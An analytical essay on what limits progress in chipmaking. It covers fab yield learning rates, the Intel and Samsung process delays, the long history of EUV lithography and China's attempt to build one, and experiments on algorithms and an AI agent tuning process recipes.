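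The survey gives a rough idea of how fast fabs learn. At the 180-nanometer generation, the share of chips lost shrank by an average of 6.5% a month. At that rate, a fab would need about 21 months to cut the share lost from 80% to 20%. It would need 11 months at the best rate in the survey and five and a half years at the worst. Some of this gap must come from differences between the chips the fabs made, but a slow fab could probably have gained a lot by copying a fast one.

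Even the leaders took longer with each generation to get through the early stage. At 350 nanometers, 16 months passed between the first wafer at any of the five companies and the point when one of them had reduced losses to 50%. By the 180-nanometer generation, this had risen to 24 months.

### What more engineers can achieve

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that rising yields come from deliberate work, whereas economists used to treat them as a by-product of making more chips. They also found that new processes slowed learning on older ones in the same fab by taking away scarce engineers. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry*, summarise an earlier version of the analysis, in which fabs improved faster when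 they assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving.

This is good evidence that thinking was scarce in the fabs of the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about a large AI workforce with a fixed supply of wafers, because the effect of the extra engineers includes the effect of the extra wafers they used in experiments.

*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models the choice between experimenting on wafers and selling them. Early experiments are expensive because chip prices are highest early in a ramp, but lessons learned early also improve more of the output.

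Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month for two years, and half its chips work. An experiment that uses 500 wafers raises the yield from 50% to 52%, which is worth 400 extra wafers a month at the old yield. If the fab runs the experiment in the first month, it gains the equivalent of 9,200 wafers over the next 23 months. In the second-to-last month, the same experiment gains only 400 wafers, fewer than the 500 it uses. A company that understood this would give up a good deal of early production to learn faster.

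Competition, however, gives companies a strong reason to start selling before they understand the process. Appleyard and colleagues estimated how much low starting yields cost makers of a 1990s memory chip. One early producer's poor yield made its manufacturing cost per chip nearly twice the best producer's, but entering the market late generally cost companies more than low yields did.

Changing the process during a ramp makes learning harder. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) models a fab whose knowledge grows with the effort it puts into learning and shrinks whenever it changes the recipe, because some of what the engineers learned no longer applies. In this model, a fab can do better by postponing an improvement, even a free one. The case for waiting is strongest when engineers understand the process poorly and the product will sell for only a short time.

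Intel adopted an unusually strict version of this policy around 1991. Under its "copy exactly" rule, production fabs duplicate the development fab's equipment and settings, even if this means buying older machines. Intel therefore knew the danger of changing too much at once long before its 10-nanometer process.

### A company that changed 90% of its steps

Appleyard and colleagues also studied two chip companies in detail, under disguised names. One, "Supreme Technologies", developed a memory process in which about 90% of the steps were new, compared with a typical 50 to 55%. The company expected a working process in two years, but after 18 months it replaced almost the entire core team and then needed another 18 months.

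The company had too few machines as well as too many new steps. Its development fab had only one each of several critical tools, so test lots waited in queues. The company had to send test chips abroad for packaging, where nobody treated them as urgent. In the third year, senior managers ordered the development fab to make chips for sale, which slowed learning further.

Managers later said they should have tried some of the new steps on a smaller version of an existing chip. But the company had already studied its earlier projects and written rules for avoiding such problems, and it broke several of those rules. Better advice would not have helped much if managers were going to ignore it.

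The other company, "Multiplex Electronics", kept at least 70% of its steps and equipment from one generation to the next. When it transferred processes to volume production, its development fab was also processing up to seven times as many wafers a week. Multiplex managed its new processes better, but because it both changed less and processed more wafers, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

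### Intel's 10-nanometer process

Intel led the industry in manufacturing when it began work on its 10-nanometer process. It then missed its dates repeatedly.

| When Intel gave the date | What it expected |
|---|---|
| Roadmaps from the early 2010s | Production in 2015 |
| July 2015 | First product in the second half of 2017 |
| Early 2018 | Volume production in the second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | Volume production in 2019 |

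Intel shipped one laptop processor in small numbers in May 2018, with its graphics switched off. Laptop chips followed in volume in mid-2019, and the main server processors did not come out until April 2021.

The small batch from 2018 met Intel's density target. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), based on a chip from a Lenovo laptop, reports 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.7 times the density of Intel's 14-nanometre process. This proved that the design was possible, but Intel could not yet make the chips in quantity.

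A normal generation roughly doubles density. WikiChip's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018), which describes Intel's technical papers, explains that Intel wanted larger steps because the time between generations was growing. The 14-nanometer process had increased density 2.5-fold, so that step and the next would together give almost a sevenfold increase between late 2011 and 2018, or a doubling about every two and a half years. But larger steps needed more new techniques, which delayed the next step further.

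The most important ones were:

| New technique | Purpose | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruple patterning | Print lines 34 to 40 nanometres apart | Four more steps in the flow |
| Cobalt wiring in the two lowest layers | Keep very narrow wires reliable | First use in volume production |
| Contact over active gate | Make circuit cells about 10% smaller | Three more steps and very selective etching |
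| Single dummy gate | Save about 20% of the area | A deep cut between neighbouring cells |

Intel needed quadruple patterning because it used ordinary lithography machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, as MacSurfer's *IEDM 2017* notes. These machines can't print lines this close together in one exposure, so the fab prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines, and repeating the process gives four times as many. A small error in the film's thickness moves the final lines, so a fault in deposition can look like a fault in printing. EUV machines could have printed the lines more directly, but they were not ready for volume production by the original date.

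Cobalt was a less obvious choice, since a thick cobalt wire has almost four times the electrical resistance of a copper one. But copper needs a protective lining, and manufacturers had struggled to thin it as the wires shrank, so it took up a growing share of each wire. Electrons in the remaining copper also lose energy by hitting its edges. Both problems are smaller with cobalt. According to WikiChip, Intel said the change halved the resistance of the vertical connections and made the wires five to ten times better at withstanding *electromigration*, in which current gradually pushes metal atoms out of place.

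The new contacts also depended on several steps working together. Manufacturers usually put the electrical connection to a transistor's gate off to one side. Intel put it directly above the working part of the transistor, next to other contacts. To prevent short circuits, Intel covered the gate with one material and the neighbouring contact with another, and used etches that removed one material without damaging the other.

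The two layout changes account for much of Intel's extra density. If their savings multiply, leaving them out would have lowered the density gain from 2.7 times to about 1.9 times (2.7 × 0.9 × 0.8). The wiring was also ambitious. Intel reduced the spacing in several layers to about half its previous value, while Cadence, a maker of chip design software, gives 0.7 times as the conventional figure.

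Intel has never published a breakdown of the defects, so outsiders can't say how much of the delay came from cobalt, the new contacts or anything else. In April 2018, chief executive Brian Krzanich blamed the density target and the heavy use of multiple patterning, which sometimes required up to six exposures for one feature. He said Intel understood the yield problems and had identified improvements, but needed time to implement and qualify them. His successor, Bob Swan, said in 2019 that Intel had set an increasingly aggressive goal just as progress was getting harder. In 2024, Pat Gelsinger, who followed Swan, called the earlier decision against EUV a mistake.

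These explanations are plausible, but managers have reasons to prefer them. Blaming excessive ambition sounds better than admitting poor execution, and a new chief executive loses little by criticising old decisions.

### Too few wafer runs or too many risks

Engineers may have been able to discover the important interactions only by processing wafers. Intel had ample resources for research, spending more than $12 billion a year on it from 2015 to 2018, more than any other chip company, though much of that went to chip design. But at three months per full run, it could complete only about 16 runs in sequence between mid-2015 and mid-2019. A few faults that each needed several full runs to find and fix could have used up most of that time, however many people analysed the data. Krzanich's remark that Intel knew what to improve but needed time also fits this explanation.

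Or perhaps Intel took too many risks at once. Leachman found that getting the parts of a process to work together becomes much harder when many of them change at the same time. One company in his survey avoided some of the trouble by changing its wiring metal between two main generations. Six new techniques can interact in 15 pairs. If a company introduces three and gets them working before adding the other three, each group has only three pairs within it. New techniques can also interact with old ones, so the real saving is smaller, but engineers still have fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong.

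TSMC increased density in smaller steps during the same period. It began volume production at 10 nanometers in early 2017 and at 7 nanometers in April 2018, both without EUV. By its own figures, the 10-nanometer process doubled the density of its 16-nanometer process, and the 7-nanometer process raised density by another factor of 1.6. Despite the names, TSMC's 7-nanometer process was the counterpart of Intel's 10-nanometer process. Published estimates of its density range from 91 to 97 million transistors per square millimetre, within 10% of Intel's.

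TSMC gave up a little density to make the process easier. Its closest wires were 40 nanometres apart, compared with Intel's 36, so it could print them with double patterning, and it kept copper where Intel switched to cobalt. TSMC didn't add EUV until a later version in 2019, and then only to a few layers, so the lack of EUV can't explain Intel's delay by itself.

TSMC took just under three years to go from volume production at 16 nanometers to volume production at 7. Intel took almost five years to go from 14 nanometers to 10, about 1.7 times as long. This ratio roughly measures how much faster Intel could have moved by copying its best competitor's choices. That is a large gain for a single company, but even TSMC's well-managed transition took years.

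TSMC's cautious approach also relied on physical production. By making 10-nanometer chips for millions of phones, it tested some of the new techniques in volume before it started making 7-nanometer chips. Intel tried to skip that intermediate step. Better judgment in this case would have meant testing fewer new techniques at a time, over more production wafers.

I think both explanations are partly right.

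Intel's choices determined how many unknown interactions its engineers faced, and the engineers then had to find those interactions by experimenting on wafers. At the start the company lacked good judgment more than ideas, and later it lacked time. An AI adviser with the same evidence might have recommended a smaller step, but it could also reasonably have made the same bet, because Intel had succeeded with ambitious steps before, including a new transistor shape at 22 nanometers.

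### Intel's 7-nanometer delay

Intel planned its next process to be less ambitious. It returned to a twofold increase in density and used EUV for some layers. But in July 2020 it announced that yields were about 12 months behind its internal target and that processors would arrive about six months late. Swan said engineers had found a type of defect that lowered yields and traced its cause. The first processor came out in December 2023, on a process Intel had renamed Intel 4.

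A smaller density target was not enough to prevent delays. Gelsinger said in March 2021 that EUV was immature when Intel designed the process, so the company limited its use of EUV, which made the process more complicated. Intel then simplified the process and more than doubled its use of EUV. It also went back to copper, with a cobalt coating, for the narrow wires.

The main shortage here was of mature tools, and the second was of time to develop and test a revised process. Engineers already knew that EUV could replace several patterning steps, but they had planned the process before they could rely on the machines. More thinking might have improved the forecast of when EUV would be ready, but it could not have supplied the missing machines without help from the toolmaker.

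### Samsung's 3-nanometer process

In June 2022, Samsung became the first company to start producing chips with *gate-all-around* transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. TSMC kept its older type of transistor at 3 nanometers and switched at 2 nanometers, more than three years after Samsung.

Companies rarely publish yields, so most outside figures are leaks. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 3nm Yield Reportedly Below 20%, Struggling for Mass Production* (2024) repeats a Korean press report that the yield of Samsung's Exynos 2500 phone processor had risen from single digits in early 2024 to just under 20%. *Here's how shockingly bad Samsung's 3nm yields currently are* (Farooqui, November 2024) cites Korean reports that the second version of Samsung's 3nm process had reached only a third of its yield target, although the first version had improved considerably.

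Samsung said that its yields were stable. Sohail points out in *Samsung Assures That Its 3nm GAA Process Has Stable Yields And Performance* that the company was already mass-producing a watch processor on the process, which seemed to contradict the rumours of low yields. Both could be true, because watch chips are small and smaller chips have higher yields on the same process. If 20% of phone processors work, the simple yield formula predicts that 67% of chips a quarter of the size will work, so a leaked yield is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the chip.

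The phone processor eventually went on sale in 2025, three years after production began. TechInsights' *Samsung Foundry Challenges Limit Exynos 2500 to Flip 7* (2025) reports that it appeared in a folding phone and was the first smartphone chip made with Samsung's new transistors.

Samsung had EUV machines and the idea for the transistor, but it probably lacked experience making the transistor in volume. Low yields put off large customers, which left Samsung with fewer production wafers to learn from. Better analysis could have helped it learn more from the wafers it had, but the leaks include too little detail about the defects to estimate how much.

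### Intel's 18A process

Intel's 18A process combines gate-all-around transistors with *backside power*, which moves the wires that supply electricity to the back of the wafer. This time Intel separated the risks by first testing backside power on wafers with its older transistors, and it published the results in 2023. The extra test process used more wafers, but it let engineers study the new power wiring without wondering whether a new transistor was causing the faults.

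Intel's 18A ramp was still difficult. The company had aimed to have the process ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2024, but yields were low and unpredictable when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers* (2026). Some chips didn't work, and others missed their speed or power targets. In August 2025, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said only about 10% of the first 18A laptop processors were good enough to sell. Intel disputed the figure.

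Intel reported that yields improved quickly in 2026. In January, Tan and Zinsner (2026) said in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that yields matched the company's plan but were still lower than Tan wanted. By April, they reported yields above internal projections. In July, they said that 18A output was about 25% above target and that the cost of the main laptop processor had fallen by roughly half since the start of the year. Higher yields, shorter cycle times and larger volumes all lowered costs, so the drop in cost does not imply that yields doubled.

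Intel's 18A process seems mainly to have needed time and wafers. Intel had the ideas and tools by early 2025, and yields rose as it processed more wafers. But engineering effort may have risen too, and the published figures can't show how much each contributed. Intel says its next process, 14A, has a lower defect density than 18A had at the same stage, after the company simplified the sequence of steps.

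TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) quotes Tan saying that yields were improving by 7 to 8% a month, but doesn't make clear what the percentage measures. If the yield itself grows by 7.5% a month, it doubles in about ten months. If the share of lost chips shrinks by 7.5% a month, Intel is learning only slightly faster than the average 180-nanometer fab in Leachman's survey, where that share shrank by 6.5% a month. Engineers now have far more computing power for analysing data than around 2000, but they also have to get many more steps right.

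## Why new chipmaking tools take so long

Intel developed its 10-nanometer process without EUV lithography machines, which were not yet ready for volume production. A Japanese engineer had reported the first EUV images in 1986, but the first products containing EUV-printed chips did not go on sale until 2019. This 33-year gap supports the claim that experiments limit progress only to the extent that the need for experiments caused it. A tool can also be late because nobody will pay for it or because the old one is still good enough.

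### How an EUV machine works

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

*Numerical aperture* (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the process, and manufacturers struggle to get it much below 0.3. The machines Intel used for its 10-nanometre process use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of up to 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print 12-nanometre lines even with an NA of 0.33.

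No ordinary lamp produces enough light at this wavelength. The machine makes it from tin:

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, 50,000 of them a second. Each is about 30 micrometres across, less than half the width of a hair.
2. A weak laser pulse, the *prepulse*, spreads the droplet out.
3. A much stronger pulse heats the tin to about 200,000°C. The tin becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and gives off EUV light.
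4. A curved mirror, the *collector*, gathers the light and sends it towards the mask and the wafer.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel entirely in a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good EUV mirror loses about 30% of the light. After ten mirrors and a reflective mask, only about 2% is left (0.7^11). If each surface reflected 65% instead of 70%, less than half as much light would reach the wafer. The mirrors therefore have to be accurate to about the width of an atom. They are among an EUV machine's 100,000 parts, which come from 5,000 suppliers, according to VerWey's history of the technology, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024).

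### From the first image to the first product

The basic idea of extreme ultraviolet lithography developed quickly despite early doubts. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented his images in 1986, the audience did not believe him. Reviewers of a similar American proposal that year wrote that chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. Kinoshita (2005) recalls in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* that Japanese and American groups developed the technique independently, so it probably didn't depend on one person's rare insight.

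According to *EUV Lithography*, a later overview, Kinoshita's first images resolved details of 4 micrometres, and by 1990 researchers at AT&T had printed details 80 times smaller. Both groups took their light from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, so they could improve the optics without first solving the light-source problem. By the early 1990s, AT&T and Sandia National Laboratories had also built a system that used a laser plasma. Researchers therefore knew the type of mirror, the projection method and the type of light source about 25 years before the first product.

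Turning these into a factory machine took much longer than planned. In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Energy stopped funding EUV research, and Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997, Intel and its partners committed $250 million to a joint programme at the national laboratories, hoping to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004. The programme ended that year with a prototype and several serious problems unsolved. VerWey recounts that a year later, a conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

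ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes to two research centres in 2006, and one of the centres produced the first EUV test chips in 2008. Samsung received a preproduction machine in 2010, and the first production model followed in 2013. The first products made with EUV took another six years, largely because the light source was too weak and unreliable.

### Making enough light

A dim source makes the machine slow, and a slow machine is too expensive to use. If a company writes off a $120 million machine, the price in 2010, over five years of nonstop operation, each exposure costs about $390 at 7 wafers an hour and $22 at 125. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometer chip needs nine EUV exposures, so the machine would add about $3,500 to the cost of each wafer at the slower speed and $200 at the faster one. For comparison, all the processing of a 7-nanometer wafer costs about $6,000.

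The target was 250 watts, enough for about 125 wafers an hour. In the mid-2000s, developers had expected to need only 115 watts for 120 wafers an hour. The requirement probably rose because the light-sensitive coatings needed more exposure than developers had assumed.

| Year | Power | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | About 50 watts | Companies' estimates for a rival method that used electric discharges |
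| 2012 | 11 watts | Sources at chip companies, printing up to 7 wafers an hour |
| 2012 | 158 watts | Laboratory demonstration |
| 2013 | 40 to 55 watts | Improved test sources |
| 2017 | 250 watts | Sources ready for volume production |
| 2026 | 1,000 watts | Demonstration, not yet in any product |

Cymer, an American company that ASML later bought, built the laser-driven sources. EE Journal (2012) reported that Cymer had reached 158 watts in the laboratory. This was 14 times the power that Cymer's sources delivered at chip companies that year. Cymer had to solve three main problems to close this gap.

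The first problem was hitting the tin efficiently. The droplets are only 20 microseconds apart, so sensors have to track them for the laser to fire at the right moment. According to Laser Focus World's *Pre-pulse technology scales EUV source power*, even a well-timed pulse wasted much of its energy because the main beam could not focus to a spot as small as the droplet. Larger droplets would have caught more of the beam but left more debris. The prepulse solved this by spreading a small droplet to roughly the width of the beam. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* reports that the prepulse and an extra laser amplifier together raised the power to between 40 and 55 watts.

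Tin debris also settled on the collector mirror and dimmed it. In the mid-2000s, suppliers considered the mirror's short life more urgent than the light source's low power. Engineers now reduce the problem by using smaller tin droplets and passing hydrogen through the chamber. The hydrogen slows the debris and turns tin on the mirror into a gas that pumps can remove.

No single change seems to have solved the problem of uptime, the share of time when the machine is ready to print. In 2013, Cymer still reported an hour at 55 watts as progress, but a fab needs a light source that runs for years. ASML and Cymer showed in 2014 that 250 watts was feasible, and reached it in 2017 with lasers from the German manufacturer Trumpf. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) attributes this to careful work on small details.

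The prepulse was an insight that a large AI workforce with good plasma simulations might have found sooner. Simulations would have helped less in predicting how tin builds up on a mirror over months, or which part will wear out first. Developers also had very few light sources to learn from. Cymer had built only ten copies of the model in use in 2012, of which chip companies had five, Cymer three and ASML two.

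### Physics, money and lack of need

The table divides the 33 years among three causes. The division is a judgement based mainly on VerWey's chronology, and the causes overlap, since companies spend less on a tool they don't need yet.

| Period | Years lost to physics and engineering | To lack of money | To lack of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1993–1997 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1997–2004 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
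| 2004–2010 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2010–2019 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| *Total* | *21* | *4* | *8* |

At first, few people believed in EUV, and chips could keep shrinking for years without it. From about 1999, manufacturers found ways to print finer patterns with older machines, which made EUV less urgent. Chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash, although Intel kept paying for EUV research. By 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC wanted the machines enough to commit $6 billion to ASML, which was short of cash. The machine still took seven more years, despite ample money and demand.

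On this estimate, physics and engineering account for nearly two thirds of the time. Even if lack of need explains all of the first period and all of 2004–2010, physics and engineering still account for 15 years, or almost half. EUV supports the argument that experiments limit progress, but counting all 33 years as evidence for it overstates the case considerably.

Better judgment could also have saved time. In 1997, an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography. Canon spent years on X-ray lithography, and Nikon on electron beams. With better forecasts, companies would have moved some of that effort to EUV sooner, though they learned that the rival methods were slow or impractical partly by trying to build them.

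Engineers also did not spend all of the 21 years waiting for hardware. ASML delivered three generations of machines between 2006 and 2013. Suppose thinking took no time, but each generation still needed a year to build and install and another year to test. The 13 years from the first prototypes to the first products would shrink to six, making development 2.2 times as fast. The two years per generation are a guess, but a much shorter time is hard to justify because some of the mirrors take months to make. If AI researchers improved chips 37-fold in about three years, as in the earlier example, almost all of the gain would have to come from kinds of tools that already existed at the start.

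### High-NA machines

ASML's newest EUV machines have an NA of 0.55 instead of 0.33. By the formula above, this narrows the finest lines from about 12 nanometres to 7. The new optics also halve the area the machine can print in one exposure (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*), so a fab has to print the largest AI processors in two halves and join them precisely, at least until the industry develops larger masks.

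High-NA machines went from installation to production much faster than the first EUV machines did. Intel finished installing the first commercial High-NA machine in April 2024. By July 2026, Intel was using High-NA EUV for some layers of laptop processors on its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). This took just over two years, compared with nine years between Samsung's preproduction machine and the first EUV products. Engineers already had a powerful light source and years of experience with EUV masks and coatings.

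Intel also chose an easier test. It can print the same layers on its ordinary EUV machines, so a fault in the new ones would not stop production. Cutress thinks Intel did this to gain experience before its later processes need high NA.

Gaining that experience took many wafers. ASML (2026) reported that Intel had processed more than a million on high-NA machines by September 2026, including those used for tests, research and production. The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* gives a speed of 175 wafers an hour for the second version of the machine. At that rate, one machine would take about eight months of nonstop operation to process a million wafers.

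Cost may now delay high-NA EUV more than any technical problem. A machine costs about $380 million, and SemiAnalysis estimates that one high-NA exposure costs 2.5 times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure, so it saves money on exposures only if it replaces at least three ordinary ones. In July 2026, TSMC had no near-term plans to use high NA because of the expense (LaPedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). By September, TSMC and Samsung had both committed to it (Leong, 2026, *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*), and ten machines were running at four customers (Huang, 2026, *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*).

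### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying EUV machines, so China is trying to build its own. Its engineers have generous state funding and know that the machine is possible and roughly how it works. The project is therefore a partial test of how much plentiful thinking can shorten development time.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a Chinese effort that involves thousands of engineers and is coordinated largely by Huawei. A team that included former ASML employees finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, about six years after the government began its wider push for self-sufficiency in chips. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that it had not made any chips by August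 2026. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

If they are right, China will have gone from the start of its push to working chips in about 11 years. The West took 22 years to go from Kinoshita's images to the first EUV test chips in 2008. Knowing what works, hiring people who had done it before and spending freely may halve the time. The comparison is rough, because the Western test chips may have been simpler than the ones China is aiming for, and Western researchers could order parts that China has to salvage from old machines or make itself. China is furthest behind in optics, where knowing the design is of little use without the equipment and skill to make nearly perfect mirrors.

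Chinese EUV light sources are also at an early stage. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source in October 2026. Cymer's sources delivered 11 watts in 2012, and ASML reached 250 watts five years later. Langdao expects mass production in three to five years.

The new source may be weaker than its similarity to Cymer's 2012 output makes it seem. *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the power of Langdao's driving laser as 1,000 watts, compared with 15,000 for Cymer's. That would make Langdao's source about 20 times as efficient, which suggests that the two companies measured the light at different points. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years.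 They also suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls.

Pessimistic forecasts also deserve some caution. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion machines, the generation before EUV, on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. A month later, ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a Shanghai company had started mass-producing them. The forecast could still be right, because James puts Chinese output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that China's flagship immersion machine has lenses from the German company Zeiss, so its builders have not yet had to make the most difficult part themselves.

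## Learning more from fewer wafers

New kinds of tools take years to build, but process engineers do most of their research on machines that a fab already owns, where the scarce input is test wafers. People who doubt that experiments set a tight limit reply that better thinking would make every wafer more informative. Engineers can choose experiments that answer more questions, simulate some results instead of processing silicon, and learn more from each measurement. These methods already save wafers, and the ceiling on process research is close to 2.5 times today's pace or close to 39 times, depending on how many more wafers they could save.

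### Engineers against algorithms

The best evidence on choosing experiments comes from Lam Research. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) turned a typical development task into a game. Players chose a *recipe*, a combination of 11 machine settings such as pressure, power and gas flow, to etch a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film using plasma. A simulator then returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its width at the top and the etching speed. All six had to meet the target.

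Players paid $1,000 per recipe for the wafer and its measurement, plus $1,000 per batch for running the machine. The engineers' time was free. Only about three recipes in 100,000 met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates played. Three had more than seven years of experience and three had less than one. They usually changed one or two settings at a time and tested four recipes per batch. All of them improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements on target at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes in 21 batches of four.

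The computer players used *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untried recipe, the model predicts the distance from the target, m, with an uncertainty, u. One common rule is to test the recipe with the lowest m − u. If recipe A has a predicted distance of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and recipe B has 14 and 6, the algorithm tests B, because B could be much better than predicted. It then updates the model and chooses again.

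Three such algorithms, given no knowledge of plasma, played 100 games each, starting from 32 random recipes. They beat the best engineer in only 13 of the 300 games. Kanarik and colleagues got much better results when they had the engineer start and an algorithm finish.

| Who chose the recipes | Cost of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | About $33 million, from the odds above |
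| An algorithm alone, in the one game that continued past $105,000 | $739,000 |
| The best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| The best engineer, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

The timing of the handover affected the cost. If the engineer handed over very early, the algorithm searched with little direction, and most games cost more than the engineer would have spent alone. If the engineer handed over late, the team had already paid for a lot of unproductive fine-tuning. The engineer also narrowed the range of settings for the algorithm to search, which made a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed.

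*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a chemistry contest. The 50 people who took part got 15% more product than an optimizer in the first five experiments, but the optimizer was ahead on average by the fifteenth.

### What the saving implies about substitution

An engineer needs 84 recipes where random search needs about 33,000, so the engineer's knowledge already eliminates more than 99% of the experiments. AI researchers would start from the engineer's level, which makes the further reduction of about half the relevant figure.

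If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, as in the earlier example of a team with 100 test wafers a month, even perfect researchers would need 40% of today's wafers. The combined team got down to 50% with algorithms that used neither plasma physics nor the pictures of the holes. Perfect researchers could surely do better, so 0.5 looks too low for tuning a single process step. We can't get a more exact figure from the contest, because it put no price on thinking and compared different kinds of thinking rather than different amounts.

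The saving in time is less clear. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor (*A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, 2023) that halving the cost might roughly halve the time, because engineers run half as many experiments. But the algorithms tested one recipe per batch and waited for each result. Suppose the engineer spent half of the $52,000 before the handover. That would pay for about five batches, and the other half would pay for 13 single-recipe batches, for a total of about 18 batches instead of 21. If a batch takes the same time however many recipes it contains, the work finishes only 14% sooner. An algorithm could propose several recipes at once, but it would then choose each one with less information.

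Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly because variation between real wafers, machines and measurements would have made the comparison less clear. The simulated results varied by only about 2 nanometres, and the simulated machine never drifted. The simulator reproduced the trends in real etching data but not every detail. The task also ended when the hole had the right shape, whereas a manufacturer has to know whether the finished chip works. If tuning single steps used half of a development programme's test wafers, halving the number used for tuning would save a quarter of the total.

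### From the game to real machines

Kanarik said in the interview that Lam already used the method on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures. Two years later, *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reported a method that found an etching recipe in five attempts, and compared this with 84 for Lam's senior engineer and at least 20 for the combined team. Five is about 6% of 84. If the method cut the number of attempts by as much on real wafers, the same arithmetic as before would imply an elasticity above 0.7.

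The comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The method first trained on an emulator of the machine, and the count of five attempts excludes the data needed to build that emulator. The final test also used a simulated machine, based on artificial data designed to resemble Lam's problem. The winning recipe produced a hole 2,256 nanometres deep, and the target range started at 2,250, so a slight drift in a real machine could have made it fail.

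Automated search has been tested on real production wafers in *dicing*, in which a laser cuts a finished wafer into chips. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) reports that an algorithm adjusted 11 settings and met every requirement, a task that usually takes an expert weeks. Its settings processed 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for the expert's, and an engineer who started from the algorithm's solution reached 4.03. The search saved expert labor, but it didn't save wafers, because it used about as much time and material as the expert did.

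Language models can now run this kind of work too. Some tests, such as *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026), have used simulated reactors, but Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, connected a model to a real machine. Their mirrors were made of alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, and each pair of layers had to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, used the laboratory's records to calculate how long to deposit each material.

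The first two mirrors were about 20% too thick, because the machine was depositing carbon 30% faster than the records indicated. The agent then used a simple model:

thickness = rate × (deposition time − dead time)

The dead time is the part of each deposition in which no material arrives. The agent used the measurements to calculate a carbon rate of 0.055 nanometres a second and a dead time of 6.1 seconds. It cut the carbon deposition from 133 seconds to 104 and adjusted the ruthenium, which reduced the error to 2.3%. A second correction reduced it to 0.8%.

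Two rounds of correction were enough because only the formula's constants were wrong. The same agent did worse with a thick ruthenium layer underneath the mirror. It assumed that the rate for thin layers would still apply, and the layer came out a third too thin. The experiment covers one pair of materials and four measured mirrors, so it shows that such results are possible but not that they are typical.

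### How engineers simulate a process step

Chip companies call their physics simulations *technology computer-aided design* (TCAD). Process simulation predicts the shapes and materials that a fabrication step produces, and device simulation predicts how the resulting transistor will behave.

To simulate etching, the software divides the space around the structure into a grid. It calculates how many particles from the plasma reach each point on the surface, accounting for those the structure blocks and those that bounce off the walls. It then uses chemical and physical formulas to convert these numbers into an etching speed at each point. The software moves the surface a short distance at those speeds and repeats the calculation until the hole is deep enough. Lam's version used a fairly coarse grid and took up to ten minutes per recipe on 16 processor cores.

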